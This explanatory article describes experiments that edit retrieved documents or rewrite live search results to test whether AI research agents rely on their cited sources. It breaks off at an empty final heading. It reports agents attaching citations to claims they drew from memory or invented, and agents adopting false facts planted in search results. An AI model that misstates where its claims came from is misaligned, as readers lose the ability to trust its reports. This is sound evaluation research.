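# Editing retrieved documents to test whether AI research agents use their sources

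## What editing a source can show about a research agent

A research agent is a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to write more of it) that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and produces an answer or a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell such agents as "deep research" products. A language model can also state facts from its training alone, which is called parametric knowledge, or memory for short. An agent can therefore write a fact from memory and then cite a page that happens to contain it. Readers tend to assume that each claim came from the page cited for it, and they can't tell from the finished report whether it did.

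An experimenter can test whether a research agent uses a source by editing it. The experimenter changes one fact in a document that the agent will read, leaves the rest as it was, runs the agent again and checks whether the new report contains the altered fact. Such a change is a counterfactual edit. The original value is the fact as the real page states it, and the edited value is the experimenter's replacement.

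### How a research agent produces a report

The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a research agent's work into query planning, information acquisition, management of working notes and answer generation. In more detail, an agent plans, searches, reads, takes notes, writes and cites, usually repeating the middle steps several times. Several models often share the job. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the open-source systems AI-Q (from Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a "searcher" compresses web pages into summaries or snippets, a "researcher" turns those into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The model that writes the report therefore works largely from notes on summaries or snippets of pages.

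The model can draw on memory at each of these steps. MS-Agent's orchestrator writes its plan before any web search, so the outline can only come from the user's request and the model's training. Anthropic's research product also starts from a plan, which the lead agent saves before other agents search, according to the company's description as quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). Search queries can also contain remembered facts. An agent that searches for a dam "opened in 1974" will mostly find pages that give that date.

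Hirsch and colleagues sampled 200 sentences from the notes of AI-Q's researcher and found mistakes in 70.8% of them. Of those mistakes, 79% were hallucinations, meaning that the material in front of the researcher did not fully support the sentence. Some hallucinations reach the final reports. They made up roughly 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 95% in those of TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model throughout and often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. These figures show that much of what an agent writes comes from somewhere other than the text it has just read, but they do not measure how much comes from memory. An unsupported sentence may just as easily be garbled or invented as remembered, and a remembered fact that also appears in the notes would count as supported.

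A research system can add citations as a separate last step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a citation agent that places the references after the research loop has finished. Such an agent looks for documents that fit sentences already written. Reference lists can also grow late in the process. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that in half of the queries to Asta, a literature assistant from the research institute Ai2, the report cited more references than the number of relevant papers its search had retrieved.

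### Citation support and causal dependence

A cited page supports a claim if it states or implies it, whether or not the model used the page. The claim causally depends on the page if changing the page would have changed the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) drew a similar distinction. Corroborative attribution compares only the content of a claim and a source, so it stays valid if a different model writes the same sentence. Contributive attribution, as defined in that paper, concerns what a model would have written if a document had been missing from its training data. In *ContextCite* (2024), Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues extended the distinction to documents that a model reads while answering, as research agents do.

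The two properties come apart in both directions:

| | The claim depends on the page | The claim does not depend on the page |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | The agent read the fact and reported it | The agent remembered the fact and cited a page that agrees |
| The page does not support the claim | The agent misread the page | The agent remembered or invented the claim and cited a page that lacks it |

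Audits of deep research products mostly distinguish between the rows of this table. The most basic check is whether the cited page exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that 3–13% of cited web addresses, depending on the model, did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive. These addresses probably never existed.

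In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 queries. They extracted each cited sentence from the reports and checked whether the link worked, whether the page covered the sentence's topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. A language model judged the last two. For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited claims passed the fact check. When the researchers let the agents search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

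Some of these failures may be artefacts of the method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge failed any claim it was uncertain about. Still, the audit is good evidence that many citations in such reports do not support the sentences they accompany.

A citation audit does not show whether an agent used its sources, and a stricter judge would not change that. The audit fetches the cited pages after the agent has finished writing and checks whether each sentence agrees with its page. The two will agree if the agent copied the fact from the page, but also if it recalled the fact and found a matching page afterwards. A failure does not show that the agent ignored the page either, since it may have read the page and got it wrong.

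*MagTrace* (2026) gives an example of an agent citing papers that support its claims without having read them. The study tested an agent that looks up the magnetic order of materials in the scientific literature, and scored its citations on whether the papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. The full agent scored 0.867. With search switched off, so that the model opened no papers, the score fell to 0.425, but a fair number of citations still held up.

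### The edit test

Separating the columns of the table takes an experiment. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Run the agent on the original pages and keep both the report and a log of what the agent read.
2. Pick a fact that appears in the report and in one of those pages, and change it everywhere in that page, including the title.
3. Run the agent again on the same question, with the edited page in place of the real one.
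4. Compare the value in the new report with the original value and the edited value.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this test on retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler setup than a research agent, in which a system retrieves a few passages once and gives them to the model with the question. They gave six open models 800 questions each, with five passages per question, and changed a value (usually a date) in every passage that contained it. Between 417 and 498 answers per model gave a clear result. Among these, the share that still stated the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen family, the share mostly rose with size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. The percentages are weak evidence about commercial agents, because these models are small by current standards and none of them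 chose its own searches.

In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the answers that kept the original value carried a citation, about the same as for answers that followed the passages. But the edit had removed the original value from every passage, so none of those citations could support its claim. Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect these answers with a standard support checker, a model that estimates whether a passage implies a sentence, and it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model answering from memory selects a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation is right for unedited pages, where even a perfect checker would pass the claim, but it fits their own test less well. The edited passages contradicted the claims, so a checker that compared numbers more accurately should have detected the mismatch.

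### Measuring the effect

The result of an edit test is a difference between two probabilities:

Effect = P(edited value stated | edited page) − P(edited value stated | original page)

The first term is the adoption rate, the share of cases in which the final output states the edited value. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which the edited value would have appeared anyway, because another page contains it or the agent produced it by mistake. Since the experimenter decides which version of the page the agent gets, the difference is a causal effect. It covers every way the page can influence the report, including indirect ones, such as when a changed date leads the agent to search for something else.

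Even for an unusual edited value, where the probability on the original pages will be close to zero, that probability is worth measuring because research agents vary a great deal from run to run. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports an experiment in which one commercial agent received the same prompt ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap between the web addresses cited in two runs was just over 0.01, and the overlap between the people, organisations and other entities named was about 0.12. With that much variation, a fact can change or disappear in the second report even if no page was edited. The formula uses probabilities because a single pair of reports is weak evidence that an edit had an effect.

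A single rerun on an edited page can end in four ways:

- Adoption: the report states the edited value.
- Retention: the report states the original value, although the document the agent read gives the edited one.
- Omission: the report states neither value.
- Open report of a conflict: the report gives both values, or gives the edited one with a warning that it looks wrong.

Only adoption of the edited fact enters the formula directly, so the effect can understate how much the agent depends on the page. An agent that drops a date because the edited page looks doubtful has responded to the page, but this doesn't count as adoption. Researchers can detect such responses by comparing how often the fact disappears in runs on the edited pages with how often it disappears in reruns on the original pages.

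Answers that report a conflict need a separate category, because the results depend on how they are counted. Qwen2.5-14B gave 140 answers that repeated the passage's value, stated the value the model remembered and objected to the source. The smaller Qwen models together gave one such answer. Abbas and colleagues counted the 140 as following the passage, which gives the model a retention rate of 13.3% (56 of 420). Excluding them raises the rate to 20% (56 of 280). In 15 of the 20 cases where the majority of human annotators disagreed with the automatic label, the answer had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the annotators attributed it to memory.

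### An invented example

Suppose a team gives a research agent 40 questions, each of which turns on one number or date. One question asks for a short report on a dam. The page that the agent read says that the dam opened in 1974, and the team changes this to 1979. It makes one such edit for each of the other questions and runs the agent again. All the figures here are made up:

| Outcome | Cases out of 40 | In the dam question |
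|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 22 | The report says 1979 |
| Retention | 10 | The report says 1974 |
| Omission | 5 | The report gives no opening year |
| Open report of a conflict | 3 | The report gives 1979 and notes that other evidence points to 1974 |

The adoption rate is 22 out of 40, or 55%. If the edited value also appeared in one of 40 runs on the original pages, the effect is 55 − 2.5 = 52.5 percentage points, so on average the page made a large difference to what the agent wrote.

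Of the 10 cases in which the agent kept the original value, at most 6, or 15% of all 40 cases, point to memory. In the other 4, the log of retrieved pages includes another page that still gave the original value, such as a newspaper article that dates the dam to 1974. The agent could choose that page over the edited one without relying on memory.

An answer that gives the original value did not necessarily come from memory, because copies of that value can survive outside the edited text. In their first version of the test, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its body. Depending on the model, between 31% and 95% of the answers they had attributed to memory had the true value still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. A research agent on the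 open web could find the original value in many more places, including the snippets on a search results page.

### The closed-book baseline

A closed-book baseline is the model's answers to the same questions without search or documents. It shows whether the model could have supplied the original value from memory. Suppose that in the invented example, the model gives the original value without search in 5 of the 6 remaining retained cases. Memory could explain those 5 but is unlikely to explain the sixth, so the team should go back to the log and look for a copy of the original value that it missed.

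Adoption is unsurprising when the model has no answer of its own in the baseline, and more informative when it has a correct one. The override rate is the adoption rate on only the questions that the model answers correctly without tools. If the model in the example answers 20 of the 40 questions correctly without tools, and the agent adopts the edit on 12 of those 20, the override rate is 60%.

Abbas and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-7B kept a claim's original value after the passage was edited. It kept the value on 13.2% of the 220 claims for which it could produce that value without any passages, and on 2.9% of the 205 claims for which it could not. Retention was therefore more than four times as likely when the model could recall the fact. Even so, the model followed the edited passage on 191 of the 220 claims, an override rate of about 87%. A correct closed-book answer shows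 that the model could have answered from memory, but on this evidence a model that can do so usually follows the edited passage.

### What retention and adoption leave open

Neither the edit nor the baseline shows whether the agent behaved well. Retention may mean that the agent ignored the page and wrote what it remembered. It may also mean that the agent read the page, found that it conflicted with its other information, and correctly rejected a statement the experimenter had made false. Adoption can likewise come from careful reading or from credulity, and the sentence in the report will be the same either way. Results from *Cited but Unused* suggest that this ambiguity affects measurements in practice. Qwen2.5-7B retained the original value in 4.6% of cases when the edited year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The model was the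 same throughout, so a difference in what it remembered cannot explain the rise. At least part of what the test counts as memory seems to be a reaction to how believable the edit was.

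## Implausible edits and the tests on single passages, 2021 to 2024

Researchers developed the edit test between 2021 and 2024 on systems that answer questions from supplied text. The language models were much weaker than current ones and did not search for sources. In most experiments, the model received one question and one passage and answered immediately. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's research agents, but researchers found a problem that affects any edit test. How often a model keeps the original value depends on how believable the edited passage is, as Abbas and colleagues later found when they replaced a year with ones further from the true year.

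### Replacing whole passages with random ones

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, did not edit facts. They built a system that wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question a retriever picked seven passages from Wikipedia, and a language model with 486 million parameters wrote an answer with those passages in front of it. The system ranked first on the public leaderboard for the task. The researchers then gave the same model random Wikipedia paragraphs instead and compared the answers:

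| Measure | Retrieved passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human-written answers (the ROUGE-L score) | 24.42 | 24.20 |
| Nouns and numbers in the answer that occur in the retrieved passages but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Share of comparisons in which human raters preferred the answer | 40% | 33% |

With a second setting of the model, raters slightly preferred the answers based on random passages, by 37% to 31%.

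The near-identical ROUGE-L scores are weak evidence on their own, because copying the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two earlier retrieval systems. The overlap in nouns and numbers is stronger evidence. The model with random passages never saw the retrieved ones, but its answers shared almost as many nouns and numbers with them as the other model's answers did, so most of that overlap can't have come from reading the retrieved passages.

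Krishna and colleagues gave two likely reasons. At least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model could often reuse what it had learned. The human-written answers also had little in common with the retrieved passages, so training did little to teach the model to use them. The researchers recommended the same random-passage control for future work on long answers.

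Larger models passed this test when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with models that had no special training on this dataset. They measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to another language model. For GPT-3.5 it was 6.1 without documents, 6.8 with random ones and 9.0 to 11.6 with relevant ones, so relevant documents changed what the model wrote. Human annotators also found that 22% of the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote without any documents were fully supported by the documents it would otherwise have received, so a fair amount of citation support can arise by coincidence.

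Replacing a document with a random passage removes information but doesn't contradict anything. This control can show that a model ignores its documents altogether, but not which sentence of its output depended on which document. To find that out, the experimenter has to change individual facts in the documents.

### Swapping names

For *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues wrote software that finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place and replaces every mention of that answer in the passage. In one example, the software replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany".

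They used four kinds of substitution. The examples below come from a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven. The last column gives the share of edited passages in which human graders found the replacement grammatical, compared with 98% for unedited passages.

| Substitution | Replacement | Example | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% |
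| Corpus | A random answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant, a fashion designer | 84% |
| Popularity | Something of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |

Alias substitution works as a control because it changes the wording without creating a conflict. Yet on questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage, it gave neither the original name nor the alias at least 15% of the time. Some of the disruption in an edit test therefore comes from changing the wording, rather than from the conflict.

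To measure reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original value and p_s the share that give the substitute. In the invented dam example, the agent kept the original value in 10 cases and adopted the edit in 22, so the ratio is 10/32, or about 31%. The ratio leaves out answers that give neither value or report a conflict, so it is higher than the retention rate over all 40 cases, which is 25%. It also covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. This filter differs from a closed-book baseline because the model may have been unable to answer those questions without the passage.

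The main model was T5, which the researchers trained further on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. With corpus substitutions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Because the edits were of the same kind in all three groups, the difference is good evidence that memory produced many of the retained answers. The ratio also increased with model size. On questions close to the training data, it rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

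The models also ignored passages partly because of how they were trained. Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory, which fits the explanation that Krishna and colleagues gave. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unedited news questions rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

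In most of their paper, Longpre and colleagues treat following the passage as the correct behaviour, but they make an exception for type swaps. When a name replaced a number or a date in questions close to the training data, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. They remark that here a model "may have good reason to doubt the quality of information". These nonsensical edits also produced many answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, which the ratio leaves out. Of 40 such answers, 65% appeared nowhere in the passage. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so the edit changed its answer even though it did not give the substitute.

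### Rewriting the passage so that it makes sense

A name swap changes the answer but not the surrounding text, so the edited passage can contradict itself. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that, after the swap, describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The contradiction is a reason to distrust the passage, but the passage also still contains the word "Washington", so the model may have taken its answer partly from there.

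Xie and colleagues therefore had a model write the false passage from scratch, in four steps:

1. Ask the model under test a question without documents, and have it write down its answer and the background it remembers.
2. Choose a different answer of the same type, and have ChatGPT write a passage that argues for it.
3. Check with a separate model that each text really supports its answer. On 200 examples that the researchers checked by hand, this model was right 99% of the time.
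4. Show the model its own background text and ask again. Discard the question if the answer changes, since the memory was not firm.

The eight models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, tended to keep their own answers when given a passage with a swapped name. They mostly abandoned those answers when given a newly written passage. With two newly written passages and no other evidence, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and between 1.7% and 4.6% for the five open models.

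The rewriting did not make the claims themselves more plausible. One passage said that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma, a town in Mauritania. But the rewriting added supporting reasons as well as coherence. The Néma passage cites an official government website and places the royal palace in the town, which a bare swap would not do. The experiment shows that the text around an edited fact strongly influences whether models accept it, but it can't separate the effect of coherence from that of persuasion.

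The answer format may also have affected the figures. Models chose among the remembered answer, the false answer and "Uncertain". This format showed them the remembered answer and did not let them report both answers.

Retention rose again when the model also saw a passage that agreed with its memory. GPT-4's ratio was 65.4% with one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, and still 50.3% with one supporting and two contradicting. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It is not necessarily a fault, because a reader with a well-founded belief has evidence beyond the passages provided.

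Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, objected that all these tests give a false document to a model that remembers the right answer, whereas people add retrieval to models mainly to correct wrong or outdated memories. They collected questions that models answered wrongly from memory and supplied real passages with the right answer. For instance, a model remembered that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the disease in the passage was cholera. Across six datasets, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The models didn't always read the passages well, and two of them changed 9% to 36% of their answers to a different wrong answer.

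### Grading edits by size

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how wrong the edit was. They took 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They multiplied most numbers by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names to three degrees, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

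Models adopted an edited value less often the further it was from their own answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for treating agitation. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. Given the original passage, which said 30 mg, it answered 30 mg, and it answered 45 mg when the researchers changed the passage to that value. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. Its answers to the 30 and 45 mg versions show that it was using the passage, though a test with only the 300 mg version would suggest that it ignored it.

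The benchmark also includes cases in which the passage was right and the model's memory wrong, so the two kinds of retention can be compared:

| Model | Adopts a false value although its own answer was right | Keeps its own right answer against a false passage | Keeps its own wrong answer against a correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
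| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |

The models almost never kept their wrong answers, as they would have if they had ignored the passages. Claude Opus kept its remembered answer 14 times as often when that answer was right. Models are probably less sure of their wrong answers, which would explain part of this difference, but a model that accepts the passage's answer when it is unsure is still taking the passage into account. Read alone, the middle column of percentages would therefore overstate how much the models relied on memory.

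Wu and colleagues measured this effect of confidence directly, using the probability that a model assigned to the words of the answer it gave without the passage. The more probable that answer, the less often the model adopted the passage's answer instead. For every 10-point rise in probability, adoption fell by 4.5 percentage points in the steepest case and about 1 point in the flattest. GPT-4 also followed passages less often when told to use "reasonable judgment" than when told to adhere strictly to the text. Adding four related documents lowered GPT-4o's adoption of false values from 58.2% to 38.3% on questions it could answer by itself.

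The first column of percentages gives the override rate, averaged over edits of every size. The same model would score higher on a benchmark of small edits and lower on one of absurd edits, so override rates from different studies are comparable only if the edits are about equally believable. Believability also affects agents that search the live web. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found adoption rates of 68.0% for plausible false values, 36.9% for fictitious or implausible ones and 12.6% for unrelated ones.

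### When rejecting the page is correct

A careful reader should also reject some edits, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate which. It states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

Odds after reading = odds before reading × P(page states the value | value is true) / P(page states the value | value is false)

Suppose the edited page says that the dam opened in 1979. A reader who remembers 1974 fairly well might put the odds on 1979 at 1:99 before opening the page. Suppose also that such a page would state 1979 with a probability of 95% if that were the true year and 1% if it were not. Reading the page should then multiply the reader's odds by 95, from 1:99 to 95:99, which is a probability of about 49%. The reader should be undecided, and either year would be a defensible answer.

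Now suppose the experimenter writes 1479 instead, and the reader puts the odds that this year is correct at 1 to 100,000. The same page raises them to 95 to 100,000, or about 0.1%. The reader has given the page exactly as much weight as before and should still write 1974. A second independent page with the same year would raise the probability to about 8%, and a third would raise it to about 90%, making 1479 the more likely answer. In an edit test, however, the other pages usually still carry the true value, so they are evidence against 1479.

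The results from 2021 to 2024 fit this calculation well. Absurd values start with low odds, and so does any alternative to an answer the model assigns high probability, which matches both main findings of *ClashEval*. A self-contradictory passage is weak evidence because it is more likely to come from an error than from a knowledgeable author. A coherent passage with supporting detail is stronger evidence, and the models Xie and colleagues tested treated it as such.

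Models can fit the pattern without carrying out the calculation. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models' confidence changes as Bayes' rule requires. Confidence rose when the evidence supported an answer. When the evidence conflicted with the answer, only GPT-4o, when stating its confidence in words, became both less confident and less accurate, as the rule predicts. The calculation is better understood as a standard for what a good reader would do, and by that standard some retention is correct.

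Agents should not be scored by a fixed rule such as "follow the page". In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) show that any fixed rule's score is the average of its scores on correct and wrong documents, weighted by how common each is. They tested 13 methods on questions with correct or altered extracts from the database Wikidata, counting correct minus wrong answers per 100 questions. With one of their two models, methods that followed the extract scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. A method that scored 70 and −70 would score 56 overall if nine in ten sources were right, and zero if half were. Relying on memory does not solve the problem, because that model's closed-book answers were wrong about as often as they were right. A good decision depends on how reliable sources are in the given setting and on the evidence for each side.

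When an agent keeps the original answer after an absurd edit, this is almost no evidence that it skipped the page. Suppose the edit changes 1974 to 1479, and an agent that reads the page rejects the edit 99% of the time and writes 1974, while an agent that never opens the page always writes 1974 from memory. The original year is then only 1.01 times as likely to appear in the report if the agent skipped the page as if it read it. If the edit is 1979 instead, an agent that reads the page might adopt it half the time, which makes 1974 twice as likely to appear if the agent skipped the page. That is modest evidence from one case, but it adds up over many.

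An agent that writes 1479 almost certainly got it from the edited page. Even an absurd edit can therefore prove that an agent read the page, though it can't prove that an agent didn't read it.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained on altered facts, some as implausible as Swedish being the official language of Japan. One model used the new fact when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, it sometimes recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and returned to the old answer. These facts came from training and not from a retrieved page, but the case shows that a model can absorb a false fact and still give its original answer.

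### Should the agent report the disagreement?

One reply is that a good agent would tell the reader when it rejects a value on a page. It could write that the dam opened in 1974 and add that one source gives 1479. On this view, an agent that keeps the original value without comment has failed, because it has either not read the page or hidden a conflict from the reader.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model should recognise when a passage conflicts with its own knowledge, identify the conflicting statement and give an answer based on each source, so that users can decide between them. When GPT-3.5 was asked to answer once from the passage and once from its own knowledge, it got both right in only 3.1% of cases, and in 57% with the best prompt. Without examples or further guidance, it recognised only 14% of conflicts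 when asked directly whether a passage conflicted with its own knowledge.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, selected 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that five current models all answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then supplied documents that argued for a wrong answer. Across these questions and others from two older benchmarks, the models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of responses when they had to choose an answer and briefly justify it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification a user would see.

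An agent's silence is therefore poor evidence that it did not read a page, at least when the edit is plausible. Silence may be better evidence when the edit is absurd. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the models to carry out realistic tasks with the documents, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. If an agent reliably objects to nonsense, its silence about a page edited to read 1479 would suggest that it never saw the page.

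That inference is weaker for research agents than for the models in this experiment. Luo and colleagues gave the model one document and a task built on it, so the model could hardly avoid objecting. A research agent may read dozens of pages, and a human researcher with as many sources would not normally footnote every misprint. Whether the agent should mention a conflict depends on how much the fact matters to the question and how credible the page is otherwise. The standard that Wang and colleagues proposed is therefore reasonable for judging reports on central facts, but it is limited as a test of reading. A report that mentions 1479 in order to reject it shows that the agent read the page, while a report that omits it doesn't show whether the agent dismissed the page or never opened it.

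## Rewriting live search results with three kinds of false answer

A research agent has more chances to catch a false fact than a model reading one supplied passage, because it chooses its own queries, sees several results at once and can search again if something looks wrong. To test how much this helps, Yang and colleagues let agents search the live web but rewrote the results to support a false answer before the agents saw them.

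### How the rewriting works

The questions came from FreshQA, a set of factual questions that Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) published in *FreshLLMs* and update regularly. FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping never changes, the number of car models Tesla sells changes over several years, and Brad Pitt's most recent film changes within a year or so. Yang and colleagues took the version of 21 April 2026 and dropped 14 questions with only two possible answers. That left 418: 147 never-changing, 127 slow-changing and 144 fast-changing.

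Each search went through the following steps:

1. The agent writes a query, and the search service Tavily returns up to five results, each with a title, a web address and an excerpt. The agent can't open the pages themselves.
2. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrites the titles and excerpts that bear on the answer so that they state the false value. It leaves unrelated results alone. If no result mentions the answer, it adds the false value to the most relevant one.
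3. The software removes the true answer from the web addresses, keeping the site's domain, and drops any result in which it still finds a form of the true answer.
4. It stores the rewritten results, so every agent that sends the same query receives the same text.
5. The agent answers or searches again, and the software rewrites the new results in the same way. After ten turns the agent has to answer.

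Cleaning the titles and web addresses prevents the kind of leak that distorted Abbas and colleagues' first results. Each question also had one fixed false value of each kind, so all the searches in a run pointed to the same wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each question. They calculated the adoption rate only over runs in which the false value reached the agent. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged the final answers, and an answer that gave both values without choosing between them did not count as adoption. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 197 of 200 sampled answers. All three errors were missed adoptions, so the published rates are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

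### The German chancellor test

The false answers to one question, which asks for the chancellor of Germany, illustrate the three kinds of edit. The rates are averages over the 14 models and all questions.

| Edit | How the researchers chose the value | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusable | A real value that was once correct or is easily mistaken for the answer | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
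| Unrelated | The correct answer to a different FreshQA question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Invented | A made-up name, or an absurd number or date | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

Adoption of confusable values ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Reasoning before answering lowered adoption. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons first adopted 63.1% of confusable values, compared with 81.9% for the version that does not.

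Yang and colleagues also report that six of the models answered correctly in 94.2% of runs when the search results gave the correct answer, so these models gave the false value in at most 5.8% of those runs. With confusable values in the results, their adoption rate was 75.4%. Changing the search results therefore raised the rate of false answers by roughly 70 percentage points, which is strong evidence that these agents' short answers depend on what the search returns.

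The software rewrote every relevant result, so the experiment measures how much agents depend on the results as a group, not how much one page matters when others contradict it. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) left the real results in the pool and added documents that truthfully answered a slightly different question. An agent asked for the official winner of the Best Picture award might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. Depending on the model and the set of questions, agents gave the neighbouring question's answer in 5.0% to 36.3% of runs. Yang and colleagues used different models and questions, so keeping the true results may explain only part of the gap between these rates and their 68.0%. Even so, their figure is a poor estimate of the effect one false page would have on the open web.

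Being able to search gave the agents little protection in this setup. Yang and colleagues also tested six models without a search tool, pasting rewritten results into the prompt under the heading "Context". Adoption was 82.7%, compared with 75.4% for the same models as agents. On the same questions, the difference was 6.8 points. It might be larger on the real web, because here a second search could only return more rewritten results.

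### Why agents believe in Teslan Fengrave

Agents adopted invented values about three times as often as real but unrelated ones, most likely because an invented name can be a possible answer. A model whose training ended months before April 2026 can't rule out a chancellor it has never heard of, and if the chancellor had changed, several search results would name the same unfamiliar person. In Bayesian terms, a new name has low prior odds that several agreeing sources can overcome. The prior odds of "11" are practically zero because no event since training could make it the chancellor, and a text that says it is the chancellor is incoherent however it is rewritten.

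The model also has no memories of Fengrave that conflict with the search results. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measured how much a supplied text shifts a model's answers about real and invented things, such as the official language of a country. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the text shifted answers about familiar real things significantly less than answers about invented ones for 73 of 122 open questions. But this explanation only partly applies here, because the question is about Germany, a real country, and the model may well remember who governs it. The explanation also doesn't account for Scholz. A model may know that Scholz has left office, which is a reason to reject the name, but agents adopted confusable values almost twice as often as invented ones.

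Some models may also mistake an invented name for a real one. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names. Such mistakes could explain some of the adoptions, but they are too rare to explain most of them.

The averages probably understate how readily agents accept invented names, because the invented values also include absurd numbers and dates, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971. Yang and colleagues do not report names and numbers separately. If, for example, 40% of the questions had numerical answers and agents adopted 10% of the absurd numbers, they would have to adopt about 55% of the invented names to produce the average of 36.9%.

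The 12.6% figure for unrelated values has a similar problem. The researchers assigned these values without regard to type, so some questions about a person received another person's name by chance. The adoptions may have come mostly from questions like these, where the type matched, though Yang and colleagues call the figure "particularly concerning" and point to answers of the wrong type, like "11".

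### Overriding a correct answer

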